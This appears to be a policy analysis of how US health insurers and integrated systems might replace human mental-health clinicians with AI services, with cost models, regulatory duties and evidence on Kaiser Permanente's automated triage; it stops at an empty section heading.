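# Insurers' cost pressure and the use of AI in place of human professionals: how to detect it, test it and regulate it

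## What payers owe their members, and where AI enters

Insurers, employers and government programs pay for most health care in the United States. In return for premiums or taxes, they mainly owe the people they cover payment for treatment and access to someone who can provide it. Most treatment comes from licensed professionals, who are expensive and, in mental health, scarce. AI software can now assess, advise and treat patients through conversation or questionnaires at a far lower cost per contact. When a payer replaces a clinician with this software, a regulator, auditor or employer has to judge whether members still get what the payer owes them. The fullest record to draw on is in mental health, where American regulators have spent years enforcing coverage rules and checking whether the therapists in insurers' directories will see patients.

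### Who pays, and who regulates the payer

A payer is whoever bears the cost of covered care, and the name on a patient's insurance card doesn't reliably identify it. An employer can buy a group policy at a fixed premium, and the insurer then carries the risk that the staff fall ill more than expected. Such a plan is fully insured, and the state's insurance department regulates it, as it does the policies that people buy for themselves. Most large employers instead have self-funded plans, paying claims from their own money and hiring an administrator to process the claims and recruit a network of clinicians. *The Regulation of Private Health Insurance*, from the health policy research nonprofit KFF, explains that the administrator is often an insurance company, so a worker may notice no difference.

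The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides most state insurance law for private employers' self-funded plans and leaves them almost entirely to the US Department of Labor. *ERISA 101* (2026), a fact sheet from Georgetown University's Center on Health Insurance Reforms, counts 78.4 million people in self-funded ERISA plans and 57.5 million in fully insured ones. KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), which also includes state and local government employers, reports that self-funded plans cover 71% of workers with employer coverage, and 85% at larger firms. AI rules written into a state's insurance code will therefore miss most people in private employers' plans. The Labor Department unit that oversees self-funded plans has fewer than 600 staff for about 2.8 million health plans, or more than 4,600 plans per employee, and the same staff also supervise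 pension plans.

Public programs also increasingly provide coverage through private plans. In Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, most states pay managed care companies a fixed monthly sum per member to provide care. KFF's *10 Things to Know About Medicaid Managed Care* (2026) reports that 78% of enrollees, over 66 million people, are in comprehensive managed care plans. The states write the contracts and set the rates, which the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) must approve. States often pay for mental health care separately from these contracts, so an auditor first has to establish which plan is responsible for a member's therapy.

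Medicare Advantage, which CMS regulates, is the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65. KFF finds that 55% of eligible beneficiaries are enrolled in it this year. *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government pays these plans 14% more per person than it would spend on similar people in traditional Medicare, so it is hard to attribute their thin networks to low funding.

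Integrated systems such as Kaiser Permanente insure patients and also treat them through their own clinicians. They have no dedicated regulator. A state agency oversees the policies such a system sells to employers, and CMS oversees its Medicare plans. Substitution, meaning an AI service doing work that a licensed professional would otherwise have done for the patient, is harder to detect in these systems. An ordinary insurer has to change a contract, a directory or a coverage rule to move patients from therapists to software, and each of those changes leaves a document. An integrated system sets its own clinicians' caseloads and could put a chatbot at the start of intake by a management decision.

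### Four obligations

A payer's coverage obligation, meaning whatever law or contract requires it to provide, consists of four duties that people tend to run together.

A payer's most basic duty is to cover mental health care at all. That duty comes mainly from the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which makes mental health and addiction treatment an essential benefit in individual and small-group policies (policies that predate the act are exempt). According to CMS's *The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act (MHPAEA)*, the 2008 act of that name, known as the "parity law", does not require any plan to offer mental health benefits, although many people assume it does. Under the parity law alone, a large employer with a self-funded plan could drop therapy altogether.

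If a plan covers mental health care, it must do so on equal terms with medical and surgical care. It cannot set higher copayments or tighter visit limits for therapy. The same rule applies to nonquantitative treatment limitations (NQTLs), which are limits not expressed as numbers, such as prior authorization or the standards a clinician must meet to join the network. An AI-first requirement, under which a patient must try an AI service before the plan will pay for a human clinician, would be an NQTL.

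A plan can cover therapy on the same terms as medical care and still have no therapists in its network. Two of the four duties address this problem: keeping an adequate network, with enough clinicians within reach, and providing care on time. The rules for these two are the least consistent across types of plan. Federal standards on provider access and appointment waits apply to plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's Marketplaces. A 2024 federal rule sets maximum waits for routine appointments in Medicaid managed care, but it phases in over several years and KFF considers its future uncertain. Self-funded employer plans have no comparable federal standard. Federal regulators scrutinize their networks mainly under the parity law, whose implementing rules treat network adequacy as a limit on care that must be comparable for mental and medical treatment.

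| Type of plan | Main regulator | Must it cover mental health care? | Does the parity law apply? | Network and waiting-time rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual and small-group insurance | State insurance department | Yes, as an essential benefit | Yes (for small groups, through the essential-benefit rules) | Federal standards for Marketplace plans; state rules |
| Large-group insurance | State insurance department; Labor Department for ERISA duties | Where a state mandates it | Yes | State rules |
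| Self-funded private employer plan | Labor Department | No | Yes, above 50 employees | Mainly through the parity law |
| Medicaid managed care | State and CMS | As the state's program and contract provide | Yes, through separate Medicaid provisions | State standards; federal waiting limits phasing in |
| Medicare Advantage | CMS | Yes, what traditional Medicare covers | No | CMS standards |

ERISA also makes employers who run a health plan fiduciaries, who must act prudently and for the members, and spend no more than is reasonable. These duties apply to choosing a vendor but not to deciding what the plan offers, which is an ordinary business decision. So an employer may be liable for choosing a careless chatbot company, but its decision to write an AI-first requirement into the plan probably isn't subject to fiduciary review and has to be tested under parity law. According to KFF, regulators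 and courts have rarely enforced these fiduciary standards against health plans, though litigation is growing.

### Ghost networks

An insurer that owes its members a network may instead provide a ghost network, a provider directory whose listed clinicians are largely unreachable, not taking patients or not in the network at all. A patient can call many of them without getting an appointment.

Researchers at Ohio State University recently conducted a secret shopper audit, in which they posed as patients and called psychiatrists and psychologists listed by the largest commercial insurers in five states, starting with the clinician nearest to an invented patient. LaPointe (2026), in *Ghost networks haunt mental health access, study finds*, reports that of more than 5,800 calls, fewer than a quarter ended in an appointment and about 60% went unanswered. Some of the unanswered calls may have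 been to practising clinicians, since a therapist who works alone cannot pick up during a session. Among the calls that reached a clinician or their staff, directory errors were an obstacle more than half the time.

Health plans in government programs also list mental health professionals who don't treat their members. *Private Medicare, Medicaid programs used mental health ‘ghost networks’* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that the federal health department's inspector general examined 40 Medicare Advantage and 20 Medicaid managed care plans. Of the mental health professionals listed, 55% in Medicare Advantage and 28% in Medicaid were not treating the plans' members.

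A chatbot answers every time, at any hour, in every county. For a payer with a directory like these, that is an obvious attraction.

### AI that decides and AI that delivers

Most public debate about insurers' use of AI concerns software that decides whether a plan pays. Waldman (2024) reported that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to identify patients it considered to be getting too much therapy, then limited their coverage. Three states deemed the practice illegal. In 2025, nearly half of the states with Medicaid managed care told KFF that they knew of at least some plans using AI in prior authorization, and fewer than a quarter required plans to disclose it.

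An AI service, as the term is used here, talks to the patient, assesses symptoms, or takes the patient through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. The dispute is over whether the service the plan pays for is the care it owed, whereas with AI that decides coverage, a therapist is available but the plan declines to pay.

Many uses of AI in mental health belong to neither group. From January 2027, Aetna will offer self-insured employers an on-demand mental health service in which members aged 13 and over reach a licensed clinician by chat, phone or video. AI takes notes and handles administration. Aetna says clinicians answered in 13 seconds on average in the first trial run, which suggests that a service can be fast without replacing the clinician. An auditor who sees "AI-powered" in a brochure should first check whether a clinician or software is responding to members.

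An insurer can use AI both to decide what care a member should get and to deliver that care. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes insurers moving AI from processing old claims into choosing which patients to flag, which treatments to pre-approve and what care to recommend. If a payer's software recommends the payer's own chatbot, the payer has steered the patient to a cheaper option that it also supplies. An AI-first requirement does this openly, but a recommendation engine can do much the same without any written rule.

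### Rosenthal's prediction, and the reply

*An AI chatbot may be your next therapist*, published in May 2023 by Elisabeth Rosenthal, a physician and senior editor at KFF Health News, explains why insurers might use AI in place of therapists. Rosenthal observed that the pandemic had increased demand for mental health care and that about half of US counties had no psychiatrist, yet the law promised equal coverage. Many therapists refuse insurance because they think the fees are too low. An insurer that has to close this gap can pay therapists enough to join its network, or it can give members an app, which would be "a cheap and simple solution". The *Los Angeles Times* version says of the app option, "It will be tempting"; the KFF Health News version has the softer "It may prove tempting".

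Rosenthal also argued that the apps were not good enough. Few had independent research on outcomes, and the Food and Drug Administration had not approved any. Many carried small print denying that they were a health care service, and it is hard to see how such a product could fulfil a duty to provide health care. KFF Health News' *An AI Chatbot May Be Your Next Therapist* concluded that any insurer's claim to meet parity with an app was "woefully premature".

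The temptation in this argument rests on relative cost, and better software only strengthens it. The judgment of quality, however, was about products from 2023. Many of these were digital workbooks, and Woebot, one of Rosenthal's examples, used answers that therapists had written in advance. That judgment cannot simply be applied to systems that compose their own replies.

Rosenthal's essay is also a little imprecise about the law. It attributes the parity mandate to the Affordable Care Act and treats a panel of therapists as what parity requires. The concern is sound, but a regulator needs to know which duty the app is supposed to satisfy. A payer might present the app as the covered benefit itself, a step before the benefit, a provider in the network, or an appointment offered within the time limit. Each claim needs a different test, and a service could pass one and fail another.

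The main reply, made by Hong and Emanuel (2025) in the health policy journal *The Milbank Quarterly*, is that for many patients the alternative to a chatbot is "no care at all". A tool that costs about $20 a month, or nothing, is therefore likely to be an improvement. Even on optimistic estimates, there is roughly one clinician for every 140 Americans with mental health problems. Nearly half of adults with a mental illness get no care, and those who do get it wait 48 days on average. Training a psychiatrist takes eight years after college, and the government was adding only 100 residency places in 2026. Hong and Emanuel concede that higher fees might attract more people to the field, but perhaps not enough.

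Hong and Emanuel want chatbots to supplement therapists, not replace them, by helping patients before a first appointment and between sessions. They think the most promising immediate use of AI is in paperwork, which takes psychiatrists 16 hours a week and helps explain why so few accept insurance. Using AI for paperwork would bring more human clinicians into insurers' networks. However, they also describe chatbots as a "first line of care", and a cost-conscious payer could easily turn that phrase into a requirement that members try AI first.

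The reply that a chatbot is better than no care is strong as an argument about the country but weaker as a defense of a particular payer. Someone with no insurance and no therapist gains from a decent chatbot and loses nothing. A plan member, however, has already paid for access to a clinician. If that member finds nobody because the directory lists clinicians who aren't available, the lack of care is the payer's own failure and a poor baseline for judging what it offers instead. Strictly, a chatbot given to that member doesn't replace a professional, since none would otherwise have done the work, but the payer may still owe the member a clinician.

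How far this objection goes depends on why the plan's members cannot find anyone to treat them. The directory errors in the Ohio State audit suggest that insurers are at fault. But correcting a directory only removes wrong entries, and higher fees will not bring a psychiatrist within a month to a county that has none. Low fees, careless records and real scarcity all contribute, in proportions that differ from plan to plan, so a regulator would need to investigate the individual plan to settle the question.

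Such an investigation begins by estimating what the payer gains by substituting AI, which shows where to look. The investigator then finds out where software is already doing clinicians' work and checks whether the law lets it stand in for a licensed professional. If it does, the investigator compares the service with the clinician it replaces, applies the parity test, and determines whether the service can count toward the network. Callers posing as patients then establish whether members can still reach a person. If members cannot, the regulator has to choose a sanction that costs the payer more than the substitution saved.

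## Estimating what a payer gains by substituting AI

A payer gains from substitution when the therapy it stops paying for costs more than the AI service that replaces it. Anyone with the plan's claims data and the vendor's contract can calculate the difference. It is harder to establish who keeps the money. Some payers have to return savings to their members or to the state, so they have much less reason to pursue them.

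### A worked example

The plan in this illustration is invented. It has 100,000 members, and 8% of them use therapy in a given year. Each attends 10 sessions, for which the plan pays $110 apiece, so it buys 80,000 sessions for $8.8 million. An AI vendor offers its service for $1 per member per month, charged for every member whether or not they use it, or $1.2 million a year. If the service displaces some share of the sessions (the diversion rate), then:

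yearly gain = diversion rate × $8.8 million − $1.2 million

The plan breaks even when 13.6% of sessions disappear. At 30% it avoids $2.64 million in claims and comes out $1.44 million ahead.

The break-even point is the yearly fee per member ($12) divided by yearly therapy spending per member ($88), so it doesn't depend on the number of members. If only 4% of members used therapy, the plan would have to divert 27% of sessions to recover the same fee. A plan with a ghost network has few sessions to divert, so its gain comes from avoiding therapy it would otherwise have to start buying. Suppose 5% of members now reach a therapist and a regulator wants 8%. The extra therapy would cost $3.3 million a year. If the regulator accepted the $1.2 million AI service instead, the plan would be $2.1 million better off without diverting anyone.

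Using real prices changes the result a good deal. The most useful set comes from the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025), an independent assessment of 15 products. Most of the products are libraries of lessons and exercises, some with human therapists, so their prices are only a rough guide to what a conversational AI service costs. Wysa, which sells AI-led cognitive behavioral therapy, lists $50 per employee per year for firms with up to 200 staff. A large payer would surely negotiate a lower price. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* caps Medicare's payment for technology-supported depression and anxiety care at $180 per patient for the first year and $90 for a follow-on year.

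| Price of the service | Yearly cost to the invented plan | Break-even point | Result at 30% diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per member per month (illustration) | $1.2 million | 13.6% of sessions | $1.44 million gain |
| $2 per member per month (Peterson, self-guided programs) | $2.4 million | 27.3% of sessions | $0.24 million gain |
| $50 per person per year (Wysa list price) | $5 million | 56.8% of sessions | $2.36 million loss |
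| $280 per episode (Peterson, prescription apps) | $0.67 million | 3 sessions avoided per patient | $1.97 million gain |
| $180 per patient per year (Medicare) | $0.43 million | 2 sessions avoided per patient | $2.21 million gain |

The last two rows show the case where 2,400 patients, 30% of those in therapy, switch entirely to software. A plan that pays per patient profits from the first patient it moves, but one that pays a flat fee loses money unless enough patients switch. Once it has signed a flat-fee contract, a payer therefore has a reason to push the service hard.

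The figure of $110 a session is a plausible guess. Hong and Emanuel put the average cost of therapy at $100 to $200 a session, and insurers generally pay less than the going rate. At $200 a session, the plan in the first row would break even at 7.5% and gain $3.6 million at 30%.

A payer can also save without moving anyone away from a therapist. The Peterson Health Technology Institute estimated that self-guided programs cut a commercial payer's net spending by $0.30 per member per month, or $360,000 a year in a plan with 100,000 members, because users who improve need less health care. Its model covers a single year, and most of the underlying studies followed patients for only 6 to 12 weeks. Because a projected saving is not in itself evidence of substitution, an auditor needs the payer's business case to see whether the saving comes from healthier members or from fewer therapy sessions.

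### When the price settles the staffing

Medicare's $180 comes from the ACCESS model, a ten-year payment experiment that began in July 2026. That amount covers less than two sessions at $110. Medicare withholds half of its share until the year ends, and an organization earns all of it only if at least half of its patients meet their improvement targets.

In Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*, Brandon Ballinger, whose startup Empirical Health works on heart disease, said that at the model's payment rates "you have to use software, not just headcount, to deliver care", though with clinicians overseeing it. Omada Health, a large digital health company, stayed out of the model because it judged that the payments would not cover good care. The title of Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* quotes Anh Kremer, an executive at the Minnesota provider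 Sagent Behavioral Health.

CMS also reduces an organization's payment if too many of its patients obtain certain substitute services from other Medicare providers. These services include psychiatric diagnostic evaluations and the first month of collaborative care, in which a primary care practice treats a patient with a psychiatrist's advice. CMS reasonably wants to avoid paying twice for the same care, but the rule means that a software company can lose money when its patient sees a psychiatrist.

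According to CMS's *Innovation Insight* (2026), insurers covering 165 million people have pledged to offer payment arrangements on the same principles as Medicare's by January 2028. Each plan decides how to carry out the pledge, which doesn't bind it to Medicare's rates. *From Pledge to Practice*, by the consultancy Manatt, calls those rates far below the market. A payer that did copy them would not need an AI-first requirement, because at $180 a year for treating depression, only companies that use very little clinician time would bid.

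### Who keeps the saving

A Medicaid managed care plan keeps whatever it doesn't spend of its monthly payments, but actuaries base later rates on past claims, so lower therapy spending eventually lowers the plan's income. If the state cut the invented plan's rate to fully reflect its lower therapy spending, the plan would lose the $2.64 million and still be paying the $1.2 million fee. It could not recover the fee by offering the AI service as an extra, or "value-added service", because, as Myers and Stauffer's *Prohibited Costs in QIA* explains, states may not include the cost of such services in the monthly rate. To get the fee into its rate, the plan would need the state to approve the AI service as a substitute for a covered one, known as an in-lieu-of service. Where a state pays one plan for mental health and another for hospital care, the first can keep the saving on therapy while the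 second pays when untreated patients go to emergency rooms.

The saving probably lasts longer in Medicare Advantage. CMS bases payments on what traditional Medicare spends in the area, not on the plan's own claims, so a plan that cuts therapy reduces its own future income less. Competition and a minimum medical loss ratio limit the saving.

A self-funded employer keeps the whole saving, and no minimum ratio applies to it. It also pays for the sick days and resignations of staff whose treatment fails, which gives it a stake in quality that an insurer lacks. The Peterson Health Technology Institute found that employers mostly choose blended services rather than the cheapest products. These services combine digital content with human therapists and cost about $6 per member per month plus $792 a year in therapy for each user. In the invented plan, a blended service would cost $13.5 million even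 if it replaced every existing session, compared with $8.8 million now. The institute thinks employers should pay less and steer people with milder symptoms to digital content "to avoid overuse of therapy services", so pressure to substitute can come from independent advisers as well as from insurers. The company administering the plan usually earns a fee per employee. It gains from diversion only if its contract gives it a share of savings or it owns the AI vendor, so employers have reason to check for both.

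An integrated system, which employs its own therapists, also keeps the saving, but diverting a session frees an hour of a salaried clinician's time rather than immediately saving $110. The system saves money when it leaves a post vacant, so an investigator should look at staffing rather than claims.

### The minimum medical loss ratio

Insurers that sell policies, unlike self-funded employers, are subject to rules on their medical loss ratio, the share of premiums they spend on care and quality improvement. Under the Affordable Care Act, the ratio must reach 80% for individual and small-group policies and 85% for large-group ones, and an insurer that falls short refunds the difference. Medicare Advantage plans must also reach 85%. In Medicaid, states set rates with 85% in mind and choose whether to reclaim a shortfall.

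Suppose the invented plan is a large-group insurer that collects $600 million in premiums and spends $510 million, or 85%, on care. (The real calculation subtracts taxes and averages three years.) It diverts 30% of therapy sessions to AI and avoids $2.64 million in claims. If the AI fee counts as care, spending on care falls by $1.44 million and the insurer must refund that amount, so it gains nothing. If the fee counts as administration, the insurer must refund the full $2.64 million and loses the $1.2 million fee.

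An insurer well above the minimum, say at 88%, would keep the $1.44 million until it next set its premiums. After that, lower claims can hurt it. For each dollar spent on care, an insurer at the 85% floor may keep about 18 cents for overhead and profit, and one at the 80% floor may keep 25 cents. Cutting claims therefore reduces the total it may keep, unless lower premiums bring in enough new customers. An investigator should request the insurer's recent ratios early for this reason.

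The category of the AI fee decides a lot, and federal rules don't settle it. They offer three places to put it.

The AI vendor's fee could count as a claim, because insurers may count payments to providers for clinical services or supplies that the policy covers. The copy of the rule published by J. J. Keller (2023) has a similar example, in which a behavioral health vendor pays a therapist one amount and bills the insurer a higher one. The insurer may not count the difference. An AI service has no therapist to pay, so on a literal reading the whole fee is the vendor's markup and none of it counts. If a regulator treated the vendor itself as the provider, the whole fee would count, including the vendor's profit. That would be attractive to an insurer whose parent company also owns the vendor, because it could meet its minimum ratio with money that stays in the group.

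The fee could instead count as quality improvement. eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality*, the current federal text, allows coaching programs and web-based interactions with members if they rest on evidence and aim at measurable results. It excludes any activity "designed primarily to control or contain costs" and does not mention AI. The nearest precedent is probably in CMS's *Medical Loss Ratio (MLR) for Medicaid Managed Care Organizations (MCOs)*, which lets Marketplace insurers count the costs of making their data systems work together if those costs meet the general criteria. Myers and Stauffer note that a Medicaid plan that outsources quality improvement cannot count the vendor's overhead and profit.

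Whatever fits neither category is administration.

An insurer that wants the favorable treatment must claim that its AI service is mainly meant to improve care, but its internal business case may well put savings first. Insurers sometimes announce savings targets publicly. Pennic (2026), in *Cigna Healthcare Expands AI-Enabled Care Management to Reach 20% More Customers*, reports that Cigna aims to save $200 million in medical costs over three years. That program is care management, not therapy, and a savings target doesn't prove that saving was the primary purpose. But an auditor who compares the business case with the loss ratio filing will sometimes find that they contradict each other.

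This check may weaken because CMS has asked for comments on which parts of Medicare Advantage loss ratio and network reporting it could simplify, consolidate or eliminate. The American Hospital Association objected to losing accountability.

### More patients, and different patients

The worked example assumes that the AI service only reduces the number of therapy sessions, but it may also add some. Someone who would never have phoned a therapist may talk to a chatbot, learn that their symptoms have a name, and then ask for an appointment. L.E.K. Consulting's *When AI Enters the Therapy Room* predicts that AI will become a first point of contact for people who would otherwise delay or avoid care. In the invented plan, about 1,300 new therapy patients, or 1.3% of the membership, would cancel the $1.44 million gain.

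There is little evidence on what a payer gains by substituting AI. *Teladoc lowers revenue outlook amid BetterHelp demand headwinds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that demand for insured therapy at BetterHelp, an online therapy company, grew faster than expected and reduced its cash business. This suggests that easier access to covered care moves spending onto payers, but BetterHelp's therapists are human. The one direct test, a randomized trial described in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026), found that a maternal health chatbot left emergency visits and postpartum checkups unchanged. With 400 participants, the trial could easily have missed a shift of 1% or 2%, which would be enough to affect the payer's gain.

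Extra use often benefits patients, since many of them needed care and weren't getting it. But it costs the payer money, and the payer usually has a say in when the software refers someone to a clinician. A high referral threshold preserves the payer's saving by limiting those referrals. An investigator should find out who set the threshold and whether anyone changed it after therapy claims rose.

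A payer can also gain by providing bad service. Economists call this service-level selection, and Richard Frank, Jacob Glazer and Thomas McGuire worked out the theory in 2000. A plan that receives a fixed payment per member loses money on people who cost more than their payment. It usually can't refuse them, but it can restrict the services they care about so that they choose another plan. Frank and colleagues describe this restriction as a "shadow price", meaning how much benefit a dollar of a given service must bring a patient before the plan will provide it. The plan does best by setting a high shadow price on services whose future use people can predict and whose users are costly overall, to the extent that the payment formula doesn't cover those costs.

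Mental health care fits that description fairly well. People with recurring depression know they will want a therapist next year, and they also tend to have higher medical bills. Suppose each such member costs the invented plan $3,000 more than it receives for them, and 200 of them leave because a chatbot has replaced the therapists. The plan gains $600,000 on top of its saving on therapy. A chatbot might also attract young members, who are cheap to insure, since L.E.K. Consulting finds that teenagers and young adults are the most receptive to stand-alone AI therapy.

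This motive depends on members being able to choose among plans, as they can in Medicare Advantage, the Marketplaces and much of Medicaid, so it is weak for an employer offering one plan. A generous payment formula can also reverse it by making people with a depression diagnosis profitable to enroll. A regulator can test for it by comparing how often members with mental health diagnoses leave the plan before and after the plan introduces the AI service, and making the same comparison for all other members.

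### Low fees and thin networks

A plan that is short of therapists can pay them more, and the gap between their pay and that of other clinicians is sometimes very large. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Trump administration takes on mental health parity* that the Kennedy Forum, an advocacy group, found four major insurance networks paid 16% to 59% less for mental health and addiction treatment than for physical health care. RTI International, a research institute, reported in 2024 that insurers paid medical and surgical clinicians about a fifth more than mental health clinicians for in-network office visits, and that patients went out of network 3.5 times as often for mental health care as for medical or surgical care.

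Differences in training explain some of any gap between, say, a social worker and a surgeon, but a range of 16% to 59% is hard to explain by training alone. A shortage should also push fees up, but instead, as Rosenthal noted, many therapists refuse insurance. The insurer then saves both by keeping fees low and by not paying for sessions its members never have.

Fixing this is expensive because a raise goes to every therapist in the network, not only the new ones. If the invented plan's $110 fee were 16% below its medical fees, parity would mean paying $131 a session. That would add $1.7 million a year before any additional members got appointments. With a 59% gap, the fee would be $268 and the added cost $12.7 million. The AI service costs $1.2 million. Rosenthal's prediction rests on this comparison, in which raising fees looks worst for the plans that have underpaid most.

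### Added supply or replacement

The best argument for the AI service is still the shortage of clinicians. Bettelheim reports that 154 million Americans live in areas without enough mental health professionals. Hong and Emanuel cite a projected shortage of more than 51,000 psychiatrists by 2036, and note that 69% of rural counties had no psychiatric nurse practitioner in 2021. An insurer that pays clinicians more in such a place mostly takes appointments from other insurers' members, while software adds to the total amount of care available.

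The argument that AI adds to the supply of care holds only if clinicians keep working as much as before. A payer could make it sincerely in January and stop replacing departing therapists in June. The test is to compare clinician sessions per member with those at similar plans that have no AI service. Suppose sessions rise by 5% elsewhere. The invented plan should then have gone from 80,000 to 84,000, and if it records 78,000, the service has probably displaced 6,000, or about 7%. At $110 each, those sessions are worth $660,000, which is less than the $1.2 million fee. The payer would be spending more on mental health than before, and its claim to be adding supply would be credible. If sessions fell by 30%, the savings would exceed the fee and the claim would be less credible.

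Fewer sessions can also mean that patients recover sooner, and the number of sessions can stay steady while the caseload shifts from severe cases to easy ones. Two other measures help interpret session counts. If most users of the AI service had no therapy in the previous year, it is reaching new people. If waits for a clinician stay long while therapists' hours go unfilled, the payer is holding back care that it could provide.

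The form of payment affects whether anyone can check who used the software, since a flat fee per member may leave no claims. Frank, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, proposes that insurers pay separately for each chatbot session, only for products approved as safe and effective, and only after the patient has seen a human clinician. The price would be a fraction of a clinician's. If it were a quarter of $110, ten sessions would cost $275, so the payer would still save money on patients who needed nothing more. There would also be a record of each session and of the earlier visit to a clinician.

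## Finding out where AI is replacing clinicians

A payer that gains from replacing clinicians with AI usually has no duty to disclose the change, and a member who fills in an intake form may never learn that a clinician used to ask the questions. Investigators have to rely on what patients encounter when they ask for help and on records the payer keeps for other reasons, such as staff rosters, claims and regulatory filings. There are six ways to check.

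| Route | What the patient encounters | Records to request | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated triage | A questionnaire, then an instant recommendation | Time logs, scoring rules, call scripts, triage rosters | Screenshots and named staff at Kaiser Permanente; a regulator is investigating |
| AI-first requirement | A rule that therapy is covered only after an AI program | Plan documents, authorization criteria, denial letters | Possibility |
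| Free AI beside costly human visits | A chatbot at no charge, and a copayment for each therapy session | Benefit summaries for several years, claims | Possibility |
| Fewer or shorter human sessions, with AI between them | Appointments further apart, chatbot exercises in the gaps | Session lengths and intervals, clinicians' schedules | Disputes over clinicians' time at Kaiser, with no proven link to AI |
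| AI counted as network capacity | An immediate "appointment" that turns out to be software | Network filings, waiting-time reports, directories | Possibility |
| One licensee supervising many AI sessions | A clinician's name on the record, but no contact with that clinician | Sign-off logs, sessions per license number | Possibility |

"Possibility" means that a payer could use the route and an investigator should look for it. Disclosure is too patchy to support a stronger conclusion, since few states require Medicaid plans to disclose even the AI they use in prior authorization.

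### How Kaiser Permanente changed its triage

Triage, the first assessment of what care a patient needs and how soon, is the best-documented case. Because Kaiser Permanente is an integrated system, its management could decide to move triage away from clinicians, so most of the evidence has come from its staff. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) represents about 2,400 of Kaiser's therapists, psychologists and social workers in Northern California and the Central Valley. They serve about 4.6 million people, or roughly one clinician for every 1,900, not counting the outside companies that Kaiser also uses.

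According to a complaint that NUHW (2026) sent to regulators, until 2023 a patient who called about a mental health problem spoke to a licensed triage clinician for 10 to 15 minutes. The clinician took a short history, asked about suicide and harm to others, and made a preliminary diagnosis. The patient then went to the emergency room, to an urgent appointment within 48 hours, or to a routine one within 10 business days. New triage clinicians spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague and needed about a year to become fully competent.

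Kaiser then introduced two other ways for patients to seek care. One is a telephone line, which opened in January 2024. In an earlier complaint, NUHW (2025) reproduced scripts that whistleblowers had photographed. Operators, who need only a high school diploma, ask one to four scripted questions in calls that typically last under three minutes. If a caller reports thoughts of self-harm, the operator transfers them to a licensed clinician. Otherwise, the operator books an appointment or refers the patient to an outside therapy company. Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025) covered a similar union complaint about Southern California.

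The other way to seek mental health care is the "e-visit", an online questionnaire in Kaiser's patient portal, where "Anxiety and Depression" is listed among symptoms such as "Acne". Members who are not already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist answer up to 15 multiple-choice questions, and the website recommends what to do next.

Clinicians have described the effect on their jobs. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Oakland who had done triage since 2019, told NPR that Kaiser reassigned her to other duties in May 2025 (*AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*). The triage team at Kaiser's Walnut Creek center has shrunk from nine to three. One of the three, Harimandir Khalsa, takes almost two dozen triage calls on a typical day. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports that as many as a third of those calls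 come from people who have struggled to get appropriate care.

Neither system resembles the chatbot therapist that Rosenthal predicted. On the telephone line, a person reads from a script, and the e-visit appears to apply fixed score thresholds. The e-visit still counts as an AI service in the sense used here, because it assesses patients by questionnaire and does work that a licensed clinician used to do. The telephone line uses cheaper human labor, though software could easily apply the decision rule its operators follow.

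### Four test runs of the e-visit

The union's best evidence comes from four occasions between April and June 2026 when Kaiser members completed the questionnaire with different levels of symptoms. The questions come from two standard screening tools, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety.

| Depression score (maximum 24) | Anxiety score (maximum 21) | What the e-visit offered |
|---|---|---|
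| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps and health classes, or a call to the local clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, or no appointment |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, or no appointment |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, therapy at Kaiser, or no appointment |

The member in the last row reported having every symptom on the form nearly every day. The e-visit gave this person ordinary booking links without indicating how soon the appointment should be. Under the old system, a triage clinician could have arranged an urgent visit within 48 hours. For the member in the first row, the form ended after the first four questions.

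Kaiser's version of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire leaves out one of the nine questions, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Its opening page instead tells people with such thoughts to call their local clinic, or 911 in an emergency. Researchers often use the eight-question version where nobody can respond at once to a worrying answer, so it is a reasonable way to measure depression. It is harder to justify in a tool that has replaced clinicians who asked every caller about suicide, because a patient who skips the opening page will not see the subject mentioned anywhere else.

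Timestamped screenshots indicate that the recommendations appeared within seconds. If they are accurate, no clinician could have reviewed the answers first. Yet a Kaiser blog post from December 2025 says that a health care professional reviews e-visit answers and that members get a reply within four hours. Kaiser has not explained the discrepancy, but both could be true if a clinician looks at the answers afterwards, or if the post describes e-visits for other conditions (Kaiser's e-visits cover about 30 in all) and the mental health version works differently.

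Four runs are a small sample, and the union gathered them during a contract dispute. Kaiser's own logs would settle the question quickly. For each e-visit, a regulator needs to know when the patient submitted the answers, when the recommendation appeared, and when a licensed clinician first opened the file. The regulator should also ask how often that clinician changed the recommendation, because a reviewer who has seen thousands of files and never changed a recommendation is probably not reviewing them.

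Meru Health and Two Chairs offered sessions with human therapists. In these tests, software replaced the triage clinician and directed everyone but the lowest scorer to a person. The software can send someone to the wrong person or send them too late.

The most serious case in the union's file involved the telephone line. In March 2025 a therapist reported seeing a new patient who had attempted suicide about a month earlier. When the patient called Kaiser about a week after the attempt, the operator, following a script, asked about thoughts of self-harm at present or in the last five days. The patient said no and received an intake appointment more than a week later. Within minutes of starting that appointment, the therapist placed the patient on an involuntary psychiatric hold. This is one therapist's report, which the union followed up with an interview, and licensed clinicians also miss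 suicidal patients. But the script had no question about past attempts, which a clinician would probably have asked about.

The therapist made the report on an "objection to assignment" form, which union members use to tell management about unsafe conditions. An investigator should request these forms early, since they are dated and staff write them before anyone knows there will be an investigation.

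### Kaiser's reply

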